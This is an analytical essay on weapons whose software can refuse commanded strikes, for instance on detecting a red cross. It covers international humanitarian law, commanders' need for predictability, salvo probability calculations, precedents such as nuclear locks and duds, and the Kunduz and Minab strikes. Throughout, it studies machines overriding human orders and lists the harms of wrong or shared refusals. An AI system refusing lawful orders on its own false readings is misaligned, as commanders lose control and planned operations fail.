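# Weapons that can refuse orders and the loss of predictable command control

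## What it means for a weapon to refuse an order

A weapon refuses an order when a rule in its software stops an attack that a person has commanded. Some engineers and lawyers have proposed such weapons to prevent strikes on hospitals, schools and soldiers who have surrendered. The military objection is that a weapon must do what its commander expects.

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, asked why a weapon with an advanced seeker could not recognise a Red Cross symbol and abort the strike. In a hypothetical case, a commander orders a missile strike on a building that intelligence staff believe is an enemy headquarters. The missile's seeker is a camera with software that guides it over the last stretch of flight. As the roof comes into view, the software detects what looks like a painted red cross, which nobody on the staff knew about, and the missile turns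 away and comes down on empty ground. If it has no radio link, the commander learns only that the strike did not happen. The building may have been a hospital, the software may have misread a tarpaulin, or the enemy may have painted the cross that morning to save the headquarters.

### Malfunctions, interlocks and aborts

A refusal and a malfunction can look exactly alike from the command post. A malfunction is the failure of a part, such as a jammed fin or a faulty fuse, whereas a missile that refuses an order aborts because its designers intended it to do so in the situation its software detected. Galliott and Scholz sensibly want every such abort to generate a log for later review, but a log stored aboard a missile that then crashes is not much use unless the missile transmits it first.

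A weapon can apply its refusal rule as written and still make the wrong decision if it acts on a false reading. A false refusal occurs when the weapon refuses a lawful order that it should have carried out. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, compare robot refusal to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which pushes the nose down when a pilot has raised it too far. They present that system as a harmless correction of human error, but add in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019. In the two crashes behind that grounding, a faulty sensor reading told the software that the nose was too high when it was not. The comparison therefore covers the failure as well as the benefit. A missed refusal is the opposite error, in which an attack goes ahead although the rule,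 correctly applied, would have stopped it.

The word "refusal" is more useful if it covers only rules about what a weapon is about to hit. That excludes safety interlocks, which hold a weapon back because of its own condition. For example, a shell that cannot arm until it has travelled a safe distance from the gun works the same way whether it is heading for a tank or a clinic. Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, treats failsafes and self-destruct features as refusals that people have endorsed without noticing, and Galliott and Scholz list a block on unauthorised users alongside the red cross. This wider usage has some merit, since in each case a command produces no explosion. But an engineer can verify an arming distance on a test range in an afternoon. It is much harder to establish whether software can recognise a hospital, and nearly all the arguments about refusal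 concern that problem.

A weapon that breaks off an attack on an abort command is obeying an order. The command requires a working link and somebody watching, and modern weapons often have neither. When nobody can send an abort, only the weapon itself can break off the attack. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomy in weapons, gave an example in an interview with Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot fires a missile at an enemy radar. During the flight, the missile switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, with no human control after launch. The radar may be on the roof of a school or a hospital. Militaries have used missiles of this sort since the 1980s. Horowitz added that in Ukraine, Russian jamming cuts the link to attack drones so often that some Ukrainian weapons now finish the last kilometre by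 themselves.

### When it happens, whose rule it is, who can reverse it

Refusals differ a good deal in what they cost and whom they annoy. Three questions sort them.

Refusal can happen at the planning stage, at launch or in the last seconds of flight. During planning, software can reject a strike because the coordinates fall on a known hospital. Grimal and Pollard put most of their machinery into the chain of command, as a series of separate systems that each make one determination about a human order, and they apply it to the extreme case of a nuclear launch. At launch, a weapon that holds a list of protected places can refuse to leave the rail. Galliott and Scholz suggest loading weapons with the locations of schools, hospitals and religious sites. For the last seconds, suppose for illustration that a missile flies at 250 metres a second and its camera can make out a painted cross from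 one kilometre. The software then has four seconds to recognise the cross and steer clear, which is too little time for anyone to get legal advice.

If a weapon refuses an order early, the staff lose a few minutes and can argue, but if it refuses late, they lose the missile and perhaps their only chance at the target. A weapon that refuses late can, however, respond to a fact that no person on the attacking side had, whereas early on it can use only what the planners' databases already contain.

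A weapon that refuses an order may be applying the commander's own rule, such as a boundary on a map, a time window, or a permitted class of target. A missile that stops at a boundary the general drew does what the general intended, even if it frustrates the captain who fired it. The rule may also come from the law of war, as with the red cross. Grimal and Pollard would go further. Their system would reject a lawful order if it found that the order resulted from human error or a motive such as revenge. A commander would have reason to ask whose rule that is, and it is hard to say.

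The rule may also come from the company that made the software. Commercial chatbots already refuse requests that their makers have ruled out. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed publicly, partly over what the company called fully autonomous weapons. According to Horowitz, the Pentagon was not asking for such weapons, and Anthropic held that large language models were not ready for them. The dispute was about terms of use, and no weapon refused an order, but a supplier can also train a model to follow the limits it writes into a contract.

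The White House has since moved to block that route. Crowell's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump issued on June 5, 2026, directs agency heads to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with administration policy. A summary by Carahsoft, which resells software to government, adds that agencies must secure a guarantee that no vendor can disable, degrade or modify a fielded system without federal knowledge and approval. Read literally, that requirement stops a vendor from secretly adding the ability to refuse orders, or activating it on its own, but still allows a refusal that the government specified and approved.

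Refusals also differ in whether a human can reverse them. Some only require confirmation. For example, the planning software flags a hospital, an officer who knows that the enemy has moved a gun battery into the grounds confirms the order, and the strike proceeds. Other refusals are final, because the designers included no override or because the link is dead. Under Galliott and Scholz's proposal for minimally-just AI (MinAI), the weapon reacts only to a protected sign that it was not told to expect, so planners who know about the cross and still judge the attack lawful can tell the weapon before launch. Nobody can do so in the last four seconds. The missile in the opening case refuses at the latest possible moment, applies a legal rule, and leaves no practical way to reverse the decision, which makes its refusal about the hardest to get right.

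### The law behind the rule

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, binds the parties to an armed conflict. Its starting point is the rule of distinction, set out in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Each side must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct its operations only against military objectives. Under the rule of proportionality, the expected harm to civilians from a strike on a lawful target must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it accepts the core of these rules as customary international law.

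An attacker may not target wounded or sick combatants who have stopped fighting, or anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender. Lawyers call these people *hors de combat*, out of the fight. Medical staff, ambulances and hospitals also have special protection, which is marked by the red cross, red crescent or red crystal.

However, a hospital's legal protection does not depend on displaying the red cross. An unmarked hospital is still protected, and a marked one can lose its protection if troops fire from it, though as a rule only after they ignore a warning. A weapon that refuses to attack when it detects a red cross may therefore spare a hospital that has lost its protection, or attack a protected one that has no emblem.

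Article 57(2)(b) of the Protocol is the provision closest to the missile's situation. It requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the attack may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. Special protection often comes with a sign that a camera can detect, whereas judging whether harm is excessive requires comparing it with the military advantage, which depends on the commander's plans and which the missile's seeker cannot observe. MinAI does not attempt that comparison, but Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a software component that checks each proposed lethal action against coded legal rules, does.

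Article 57 was written with a pilot or a forward observer in mind, someone who could notice that a target was protected. Once a missile like Horowitz's has left the aircraft, nobody is in a position to notice, so its user can comply with the letter of the provision by never finding out. A seeker that can recognise a red cross would make it possible to detect a protected target at the last point when the attack can be stopped, and this is the best legal argument for building one.

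### Why the soldier's duty does not carry over

Writers on this subject rely on a comparison with soldiers, who must sometimes refuse orders too. Military law requires obedience by default. In Australia, according to Walker-Munro's *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, a soldier may presume that an order is lawful if it comes from a superior acting within his or her professional competence and is not clearly illegal. The presumption does not cover manifestly unlawful orders, of which the standard example is an order to shoot prisoners. Australia's Defence Force Discipline Act 1982 protects a person who obeyed an unlawful order only if that person did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that it was unlawful. The grounds for refusal vary by country. Grimal and Pollard report that American soldiers may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, while German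 practice also requires an order to be compatible with human dignity and to serve a purpose of the service.

Given what the staff knew, the order to the missile was not unlawful, let alone manifestly unlawful. The seeker detected something the commander did not know, and Article 57(2)(b) covers that situation. The closest human parallel is a pilot who sees the cross during the attack run and breaks off the attack, and few officers would call that pilot disobedient.

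Even when an order is criminal, the duty to refuse it cannot pass to the weapon, because a legal duty needs somebody who can hold it and answer for breaking it. A court can convict a gunner who shoots prisoners on command, but not a weapon's seeker. A test of what the accused knew or should have known cannot be applied to software that outputs a recognition score. Grimal and Pollard acknowledge an objection from the legal scholar Tetyana Krupiy, who argues that disobeying an unlawful order takes agency and nuanced reasoning. Galliott and Scholz do not claim that their weapon has these abilities. They doubt that autonomous systems will bear moral responsibility in the near term, and describe them as carrying out value-laden decisions that people built into the design and code.

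A weapon's refusal also differs from a soldier's in practice. Walker-Munro writes that soldiers have a duty to seek clarification of an ambiguous order, but a missile seconds from impact has no time to do so. Soldiers also refuse individually, each based on their own view of the facts, while a thousand missiles with the same software may all turn away because of one fault or one decoy.

The duties therefore stay with the people who specify, approve and launch the weapon. Walker-Munro expects soldiers who work with autonomous systems to learn how the systems reach their recommendations and to verify what they can before acting. Grimal and Pollard go further and argue that the duty to take precautions will oblige future commanders to use machines that question orders, and to respect their refusals. They tie this to a forecast that such machines will count, at first sight, as "conscious", but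 the legal argument does not need such a large claim. If a commander must take every feasible precaution, using a missile with a better seeker may be one of them, for the same reason that using an up-to-date map is.

### Weapons that choose targets and weapons that only refuse

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This is close to the definition in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what, when or where it will strike. Such a weapon need not use artificial intelligence. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships, can engage incoming missiles by algorithm once an operator switches it to that mode. Horowitz counts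 about 40 militaries that have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

No treaty defines autonomous weapons. In July, Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what the term means. The closest to common ground is the work of a group of government experts who meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on particularly harmful arms. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. A system still counts if a human set the parameters of the target. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026, transcript). Turkey immediately stated,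 in another United Nations transcript, that it regards the agreed characterisation as descriptive only.

The missile over the hospital falls outside all of these definitions because a person chose the building and the weapon only ruled it out as a target. Galliott and Scholz deliberately designed their proposal this way, with target data that come from outside the weapon. Refusal therefore does not require autonomy in the contested sense, and a military that wants no autonomous weapons could still fit its cruise missiles with the ability to refuse. The position changes if the missile turns away from the hospital and then searches for something else to hit, because it is then selecting a target.

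### Who disagrees with whom

The case for letting weapons refuse orders comes mainly from Arkin, from Grimal and Pollard, and from Galliott and Scholz, who call it a moral imperative. Amnesty International does not join them, though it objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order. One argument against refusal is that commanders need to know what a weapon will do. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the department's AI "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision", which is hard to reconcile with a missile that can refuse an order. (The same report describes a targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor.) Other critics are concerned with restraint. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) point out in *Programmed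 to Obey* that the law permits force against lawful targets but never requires it, so a soldier may spare an enemy he could legally kill. A machine that refuses only what the law forbids would still strike everything else. Holland Michel worries that users would lose the choice to follow the law if the weapon made breaking it impossible.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has concentrated on limiting autonomous weapons themselves. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) proposed a ban on systems that target humans directly, and a rule that would allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants prohibitions. In November 2026 the states party to the Convention gave their experts two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous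 weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the ICRC's response, which again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Generals and humanitarians both want a weapon whose behaviour its user can foresee, and anyone who proposes a weapon that can refuse orders has to satisfy both groups.

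## What commanders need from a weapon and what refusal costs them

A commander who orders a strike has usually committed other people to its result before the missile lands. For example, infantry start across a field at a set minute because the missile should by then have destroyed the machine gun covering that field. If the missile turns away because its software has detected a red cross on the target's roof, the infantry are under fire in the open, and nobody on the staff knows why the missile didn't strike.

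Commanders combine many weapons and people into one plan, and they can do so only if they can foresee what each will do. A weapon that can refuse adds a decision that no one on the staff made and that nobody can question in time. It also tends to refuse when something at the target differs from what the staff expected, so the plan loses a part when it is already going wrong. This military objection applies even if the software is good and no commander wants to bomb a hospital.

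Grimal and Pollard concede that machines that refuse orders might add to what Clausewitz called "friction", meaning whatever makes real war differ from war on paper. As a remedy, they propose splitting the decision into separate checks. This may make each check easier to build, but it does not obviously reduce friction. Suppose there are five checks, and each wrongly blocks 2% of lawful orders, independently of the others. Together they would block 9.6% of lawful orders.

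Foresight matters more as weapons become more autonomous, because if nobody can step in after launch, the staff have to anticipate everything beforehand. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

### Reliability and predictability

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability for military AI as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Its list of definitions also includes robustness, steerability and controllability, but not predictability, which is how well a commander can foresee what the weapon will do in a given situation.

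A weapon can be reliable without being predictable. For example, two missiles might each work nine times in ten. The first fails at random, while the second always works in clear air and always fails in smoke, which covers one target in ten. A commander who can see the smoke knows when the second missile will fail, but cannot know when the first will.

Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, argues that a single reliability score tells a user very little. A rifle that works in a laboratory may jam in a sandy desert, where a marine who keeps clearing the sand from it will get better results than a novice. Predictability also depends on who is predicting. A dog's owner, for example, can foresee behaviour that surprises a stranger. Wood's most useful example is the anti-radiation missile, described by Horowitz, which homes in on radar and generally cannot tell a civilian transmitter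 from a military one. If a careless user fires such missiles where both are present, they "predictably misbehave". Wood returned to the point in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), arguing that users of a reliable weapon can predict fairly well when it will hit the wrong thing.

The same reasoning partly applies to refusals, since a staff that has a map of the town's clinics and knows the seeker well can foresee many of them. But the MinAI weapon that Galliott and Scholz propose reacts only to signs that the planners did not expect. A commander can therefore know the rule and still be unable to foresee any particular refusal.

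The rule is at least easy to learn, because MinAI's constraints are few and hard-coded and leave much less to interpret than Arkin's ethical governor does. The software that detects a cross on a roof is harder to understand. Galliott and Scholz acknowledge that the best object-recognition systems are neural networks, and they also criticize deep-learning systems as hard to interpret, explain and control. A commander may therefore fully understand the rule "abort on detecting a red cross" without knowing what the software will classify as a red cross.

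### Whether a refusal counts as a failure

The words "as required" leave open whose requirements count. Suppose a commander fires a hundred missiles at targets the staff believe are lawful, and ten refuse to strike. One of the ten was heading for a hospital, and the other nine detected a cross where there was none. The manufacturer can claim that all ten performed as required, because the contract called for a missile that aborts when it detects a cross, but the commander still has ten targets standing.

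Both are partly wrong. If the hospital still had its legal protection, the commander could not lawfully attack it, so the refusal took away nothing the commander was entitled to. The nine false refusals are failures for the user, even though no part broke and the software applied its rule. The contract can settle the question by capping false refusals at, say, one in every hundred lawful attacks. Without a cap, a supplier could build a missile that hardly ever attacks and advertise it as highly reliable.

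Directive 3000.09 sets a different test, requiring that a weapon "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts (quoted in Deveraux's *A Human-Centric Framework*, a 2026 study for the US Army War College). A missile that refuses according to its specification may be performing as required, but if the officer who fired it had never heard of the refusal rule, it is hard to argue that it functioned as that officer anticipated. A refusing weapon can pass both tests only if the rule is in its specification and its users have been trained on it.

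The requirement can be read more generously. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* paraphrases one of the memorandum's standards as "steerable to the commander's intent", although the White House's own definition mentions only "a given set of objectives". Most commanders who order a strike on an enemy headquarters would be horrified to learn that it had hit a hospital ward full of patients. On this reading, a missile that spares the hospital follows the commander's intent better than one that carries out the order.

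Officers have some sympathy for people who disobey orders. Grimal and Pollard open their article with a remark by Jacky Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, who was furious with one of his captains after the battle of Dogger Bank in 1915: "Any fool can obey an order." But Fisher wanted captains who would ignore a signal to press the attack, whereas a weapon that refuses can only do less than its commander asked and cannot make up for that by finding another way to win the battle.

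### The costs, one at a time

The most obvious consequence of a refusal is that the target survives, which is worst when the target can move. Suppose a mobile rocket launcher stays in the open for twelve minutes and a missile takes eight to reach it. If the missile refuses in its last seconds, a replacement arrives at minute sixteen at the earliest, after the launcher has gone. The launcher's crew may also have seen the first missile come down nearby, which would make them more careful in future.

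A refusal exposes the infantry in the field whether or not the cross was real. The commander can guard against this by holding them back until somebody confirms the hit, but waiting gives the enemy a warning and a few minutes to act on it. That delay comes with every strike by such a weapon, including those it does not refuse.

Refusal is most dangerous in a defensive weapon. A cruise missile that aborts can usually come down somewhere harmless, but if a ship's gun does not fire, the incoming missile hits the ship. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second reaches the ship 20 seconds after radar detects it six kilometres away. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) describes a similar error, in which a warhead gets "a free ride" because the defence mistakes it for a decoy and does not fire at it. Deveraux treats protection against incoming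 missiles separately from other uses of autonomy, and anyone who specifies refusals should do the same. A rule that suits a cruise missile may be a bad one for a Phalanx gun, although the gun's rules must still take airliners into account.

Refusal disrupts coordinated attacks more than single ones because each step relies on those before it. A missile might be sent to destroy a radar so that aircraft can fly through the gap. If it refuses because the radar stands on a hospital roof, the aircraft meet a working air defence. Even a small chance of failure at each step adds up quickly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016) finds that if interceptors succeed 95% of the time and one is fired at each of five incoming missiles, the chance that at least one missile gets through is almost one in four. By the same calculation, a five-step attack goes entirely to plan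 77% of the time if each step has a 95% chance of success, and 59% of the time if each step has a 90% chance.

Commanders usually compensate for failures by firing more weapons. According to Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), the claim that the US system against long-range missiles was effective in the "high 90s" depended on firing four interceptors at each target, which limited the system's 28 interceptors to about seven attackers at once. If refusals raised the requirement to five interceptors per target, the same 28 would cover only five attackers. An army that fires four missiles at each target instead of three needs a third more missiles, plus the trucks, crews and money to support them.

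The commander also has to answer for the result. Deveraux proposes procedures for investigating unintended engagements, including a mishap database like the one for aviation safety. The same database could record refusals, since an attack that did not happen may also need explaining. Deveraux argues that people always control autonomous weapons, because they design them, assign their missions and decide when and where to use them. If so, a commander who launches a missile with a known refusal rule has accepted its refusals as well. That is fair only if somebody has told the commander the rule and how often the missile applies it wrongly. Even then, the commander cannot explain the outcome unless the missile transmitted its log before it crashed.

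Commanders have some protection in court under the Rendulic rule, which Wood cites. The rule comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, and it has judges assess a commander's decision on the information reasonably available at the time. A general who wants to know why an attack failed can also judge the commander on information that emerged later.

### What a shared refusal does to a salvo

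How much it helps to fire extra missiles depends on why they refuse. Suppose each missile has a 70% chance of success, and a commander fires three at a lawful target that one hit will destroy. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 30% × 30% × 30%, or 2.7%, so the salvo succeeds 97.3% of the time.

If each missile also wrongly refuses 10% of the time, independently of the others, because of a problem such as a smear on its lens or a bad viewing angle, its chance of success falls to 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. All three fail with probability 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 0.051, so the salvo succeeds 94.9% of the time. Adding a fourth missile more than makes up for the loss.

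Suppose instead that the refusals have a single cause, such as a tarpaulin on the roof that the software mistakes for a red cross from any angle. All three missiles run the same software, so one time in ten they all turn away. Otherwise the salvo has a 97.3% chance of success, which makes the overall chance 0.9 × 0.973, or 87.6%.

| Missiles fired | No refusals | 10% refusals, independent | 10% refusals, shared |
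|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 86.3% | 81.9% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 98.1% | 89.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 89.8% |

With shared refusals, the chance of success never exceeds 90%, however many missiles the commander fires. A single missile refuses 10% of the time in either case, so its average refusal rate doesn't reveal the difference. For the three-missile salvo, shared refusals at only 2.4% lower the chance of success as much as independent refusals at 10%, and shared refusals at 10% lower it as much as independent refusals at about 28%. A commander should therefore worry much more about whether the missiles refuse together than about how often each one refuses.

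Wilkening's model of missile defence has the same structure. In simplified notation, the chance of destroying a target is

K = [1 − P(common failure)] × P(kill | no common failure).

Firing more interceptors raises only the second factor, so there is a limit to how much it can improve the defence. One of Wilkening's examples of a common failure is mistaking a warhead for a decoy, which is the same sort of error as mistaking a tarpaulin for a cross.

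Analysts have often ignored the chance that weapons will fail together. Davis, in *Probabilistic Dependencies in Combat Models*, criticises what he calls the "naive calculation" of how many Soviet warheads it would take to destroy an American missile silo. It treated the warheads as independent, although several rode on the same missile and would all be lost if it failed. With the figures Davis uses, 0.85 for reliability and 0.65 for the chance that a working warhead destroys the silo, two independent warheads have an 80% chance of destroying it. The chance falls to 75% if both ride on one missile and all the unreliability comes from the missile. Analysts often assumed that planners would avoid the problem by aiming warheads from different missiles at each silo.

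Davis also warns against looking only at averages. Suppose an army fires three missiles at each of 20 targets every night, and a software fault affects the whole stock one night in ten. On most nights it destroys 19 or 20 targets, and on the bad night none. The average, 17.5, matches neither kind of night. If the missiles instead refused independently at the same rate, the army would destroy about 19 targets a night, and the commander could plan on that.

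Mixing missiles with different cameras and software can keep one tarpaulin from fooling them all, but only if the missiles differ in the part that goes wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* describes a shared fault in the same American system against long-range missiles. One interceptor reportedly failed a test because of a battery problem that was apparently common to every interceptor of both types, CE-I and CE-II. The problem had not shown up in earlier, less stressful tests. Two refusal programs trained on the same pictures of red crosses could share a blind spot in the same way.

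Mixing missiles so that their errors differ protects the commander from having them all wrongly refuse at once. It also increases the danger to patients when the building really is a hospital and every missile should refuse, a risk usually missing from the military objection. Suppose that each of three missiles detects a real cross 90% of the time and, when it misses the cross, hits the building 70% of the time. If all three detect or miss the cross together, the chance that at least one hits the hospital is 9.7%. If their errors are independent, the chance roughly doubles to 19.6%, because any one of the three can miss the cross.

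Linking the missiles so that one detection turns them all away cuts the chance of hitting the hospital to about 0.1%. But if each missile also wrongly detects a cross 10% of the time, independently of the others, the salvo destroys a lawful target only 71% of the time, which is hardly better than one missile without a refusal rule. No arrangement of the same three detectors is best for both the commander and the hospital, so whoever specifies the weapon has to choose between them or pay for better detectors.

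All these figures assume that the rates are known, but estimates made before a war can prove wrong in combat. Wilkening reports that the Patriot interceptor's chance of a kill in the 1991 Gulf War was apparently between 0.09 and 0.25, and possibly lower, far below the original estimate. This was partly because badly built Iraqi missiles swerved and broke up in flight, and their fragments acted as unintended decoys. A refusal rate measured on a controlled test range could be wrong for equally accidental reasons.

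### Locks, safeties and duds

Militaries already own many weapons that do not always fire on command, the most elaborate of which are nuclear. American weapon engineers describe their task as "always/never", meaning that a nuclear weapon must always work when the President orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. Since the 1960s, locks called permissive action links have prevented many US warheads from arming until the crew enters a code sent down the chain of command. Other devices inside a warhead check that it has undergone acceleration like that of a real launch.

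Every lock that makes an unauthorised nuclear explosion less likely can also stop an authorised one. For decades, the US Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles, partly because a submerged boat might not receive the code. Nuclear forces therefore provide a precedent for weapons that withhold fire. Officers resisted those locks for reasons very close to the current objection to weapons that can refuse orders.

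However, a coded lock is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it establishes only that an order is genuine and does not check what the weapon will hit. Once the crew has entered the code, a warhead that did not go off would fail the "always" requirement. A missile that refuses to strike because there is a red cross on the target is refusing an order that everybody agrees is genuine.

Supporters of refusal can reply that the government can write the red cross rule into the specification, just as it wrote the rule about codes. When the weapon refuses, it then follows a standing order from the top of the chain of command over a later order from a much lower-ranking officer, who would not have given it if he had seen the roof. This answers the complaint that the weapon is following somebody else's rule, at least where the government did write the rule.

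The comparison with coded locks does not answer the complaint about errors, because a lock only compares one number with another and is hardly ever mistaken, whereas the missile has to interpret a picture of a roof in a few seconds. In 1968 the United States set a limit of one in a billion on the chance that a nuclear weapon would detonate by accident over its lifetime in normal conditions. Nobody could show that a camera that looks for red crosses meets a similar limit. Regan and Davidovic hold that a state must rigorously test an AI-enabled weapon's safety and reliability before deploying it, and Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* asks why developers do not apply the engineering practices for conventional weapons to AI to the same extent. A detector that can stop a strike is as much a part of the weapon as its fuse, and a military could reasonably demand comparable evidence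 for both.

Conventional arming interlocks carry over even less well, since they respond to the weapon's own condition. Friend-or-foe systems are a much closer match because they respond to a fact about the target. An air-defence battery sends a radio challenge to an aircraft, and a correct coded reply can block a shot that the crew would otherwise take. Commanders accept this because it protects their own pilots, though the system can fail. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado whose identification equipment was probably not working, and killed both crew. A red cross is also easier to fake than the coded reply, which is secret and changes regularly, because the cross is meant to be public and anyone can paint one.

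Duds are the strongest precedent for accepting weapons that refuse. Every army fires shells knowing that some will not explode. A 10% dud rate lowers a salvo's chance of success by the same amount as a 10% rate of independent refusals, from 97.3% to 94.9% in the example, and gunners respond by firing more. A commander who accepts duds at that rate has little reason to reject independent refusals at the same rate, especially since refusals are meant to spare places like hospitals, which duds spare only by luck. The comparison does not extend to shared refusals. Most duds fall more or less at random across targets, while refusals will cluster where there are many crosses and white flags, or things that look like them, which in practice means towns. An enemy can also cause refusals deliberately, for example by painting a cross on a roof, but cannot make shells fail that way.

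## Which wrongful strikes a refusal could prevent

Those drawbacks are acceptable only if refusal stops enough wrongful strikes, and how many it can stop depends on why strikes go wrong. A commander may knowingly order a crime. More often, staff order an attack in good faith based on wrong or outdated information. People may also move into the target area after launch, or troops may fire on their own side by mistake. A weapon can respond only to what its sensors detect and what its memory holds, and it would need different information to recognize each of these causes.

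| Cause | What the weapon would have to detect or know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly unlawful order | That the target is protected, whatever the person giving the order has entered | The same person may control the settings |
| Wrong or stale data | Something at the target that contradicts the order, or a better list than the planners used | Many protected places carry no sign |
| Scene changed after launch | People or vehicles arriving in the last seconds | Their arrival does not always make the attack unlawful |
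| Fire on one's own side | Where friendly troops are, or who they are | Beacons fail, and small arms have no sensors |

### Orders the commander knows are unlawful

If an officer orders an armed drone to fire on prisoners standing in a yard with their hands up, the drone can refuse, provided its software recognises surrender. It has an advantage over a soldier given the same order because, as Grimal and Pollard point out, a machine has no job, life or family to fear for.

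But many crimes have no visible sign that a camera could recognise. If an officer orders the shelling of a village in revenge, the seeker detects houses. The order is criminal because there is no military target among them, and to refuse it, the weapon would need that information from someone other than the people who supplied the target.

A commander who wants to destroy a working hospital can also get around MinAI. Its weapon ignores any sign it has been set to expect, so he can set the missile to expect a red cross and it will not turn away. The risk that a prosecutor might later find this false entry may deter some people.

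### Kunduz: a listed hospital

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship, which circles its target and fires cannon from its side, attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, including patients and staff. In a report published in April 2016, US Central Command investigators found that the crew had meant to hit a different building, which they believed the Taliban held.

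The aircraft had taken off early, without a full briefing or the no-strike list, the military's list of protected sites. Its data link then failed. When the crew entered the coordinates of the intended target, their sensors pointed to an open field. They searched nearby for a large building that matched the description they had received by radio, and chose the hospital. They read its coordinates to their headquarters before firing. The hospital was on the headquarters' copy of the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match.

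This is the strongest of the three cases for refusal, and the rule that would have helped does not need a camera. A fire-control computer that permanently stored the no-strike list could have stopped the guns from firing as soon as they pointed at a listed building, without relying on the briefing, the data link or an alert officer at headquarters. Even a late refusal would have helped, because the gunship fired 211 shells over about half an hour, and MSF staff were phoning officials during the attack to get it stopped.

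A weapon designed to detect a red cross would probably not have prevented the strike. MSF had marked the roof with its own flags, not the protective emblem of the Geneva Conventions. At night, gunships also rely heavily on infrared cameras, which register heat rather than the colours of a flag.

### Minab: a school in an old database

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175 dead, and Egypt Independent cites Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. Later counts are lower and closer together. Hindustan Times' *US strike on Minab school, anti-govt protest crackdown* reports that a UN fact-finding mission put the dead at over 150, including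 about 120 children. A Bloomberg report carried in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

The missiles apparently went where their users sent them. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN mission found the school building was the intended point of impact. Reuters (2026) reported in March, citing two sources, that outdated targeting data might explain the strike. TRT World, citing the New York Times, reported that officers at Central Command had produced the coordinates using that data, which came from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

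The school's site had once been part of a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* describes satellite pictures showing that, by 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database planners use to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting that database.

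Much of this account comes from officials who spoke anonymously. More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame or released its investigators' findings (Associated Press, 2026). According to the Bloomberg report, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but advisers to the defence secretary planned to withhold its findings until after the November 2026 elections at the earliest.

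A camera could have detected the brightly painted walls, football pitch, rows for assembly and play markings shown in the pictures from 2018. The UN mission called the school "clearly identifiable". But none of the features is a protective emblem, and the Geneva Conventions do not give ordinary schools one. A missile that refused only on detecting such an emblem would not have refused this strike.

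The missile could have stopped this strike with its own seeker only if its software could recognise a school from its layout and decorations, while approaching at an angle and speed that left a few seconds at most. That is much harder than finding a cross. A barracks might also have a painted wall and a football pitch, so a rule broad enough to spare this school would cause more false refusals elsewhere.

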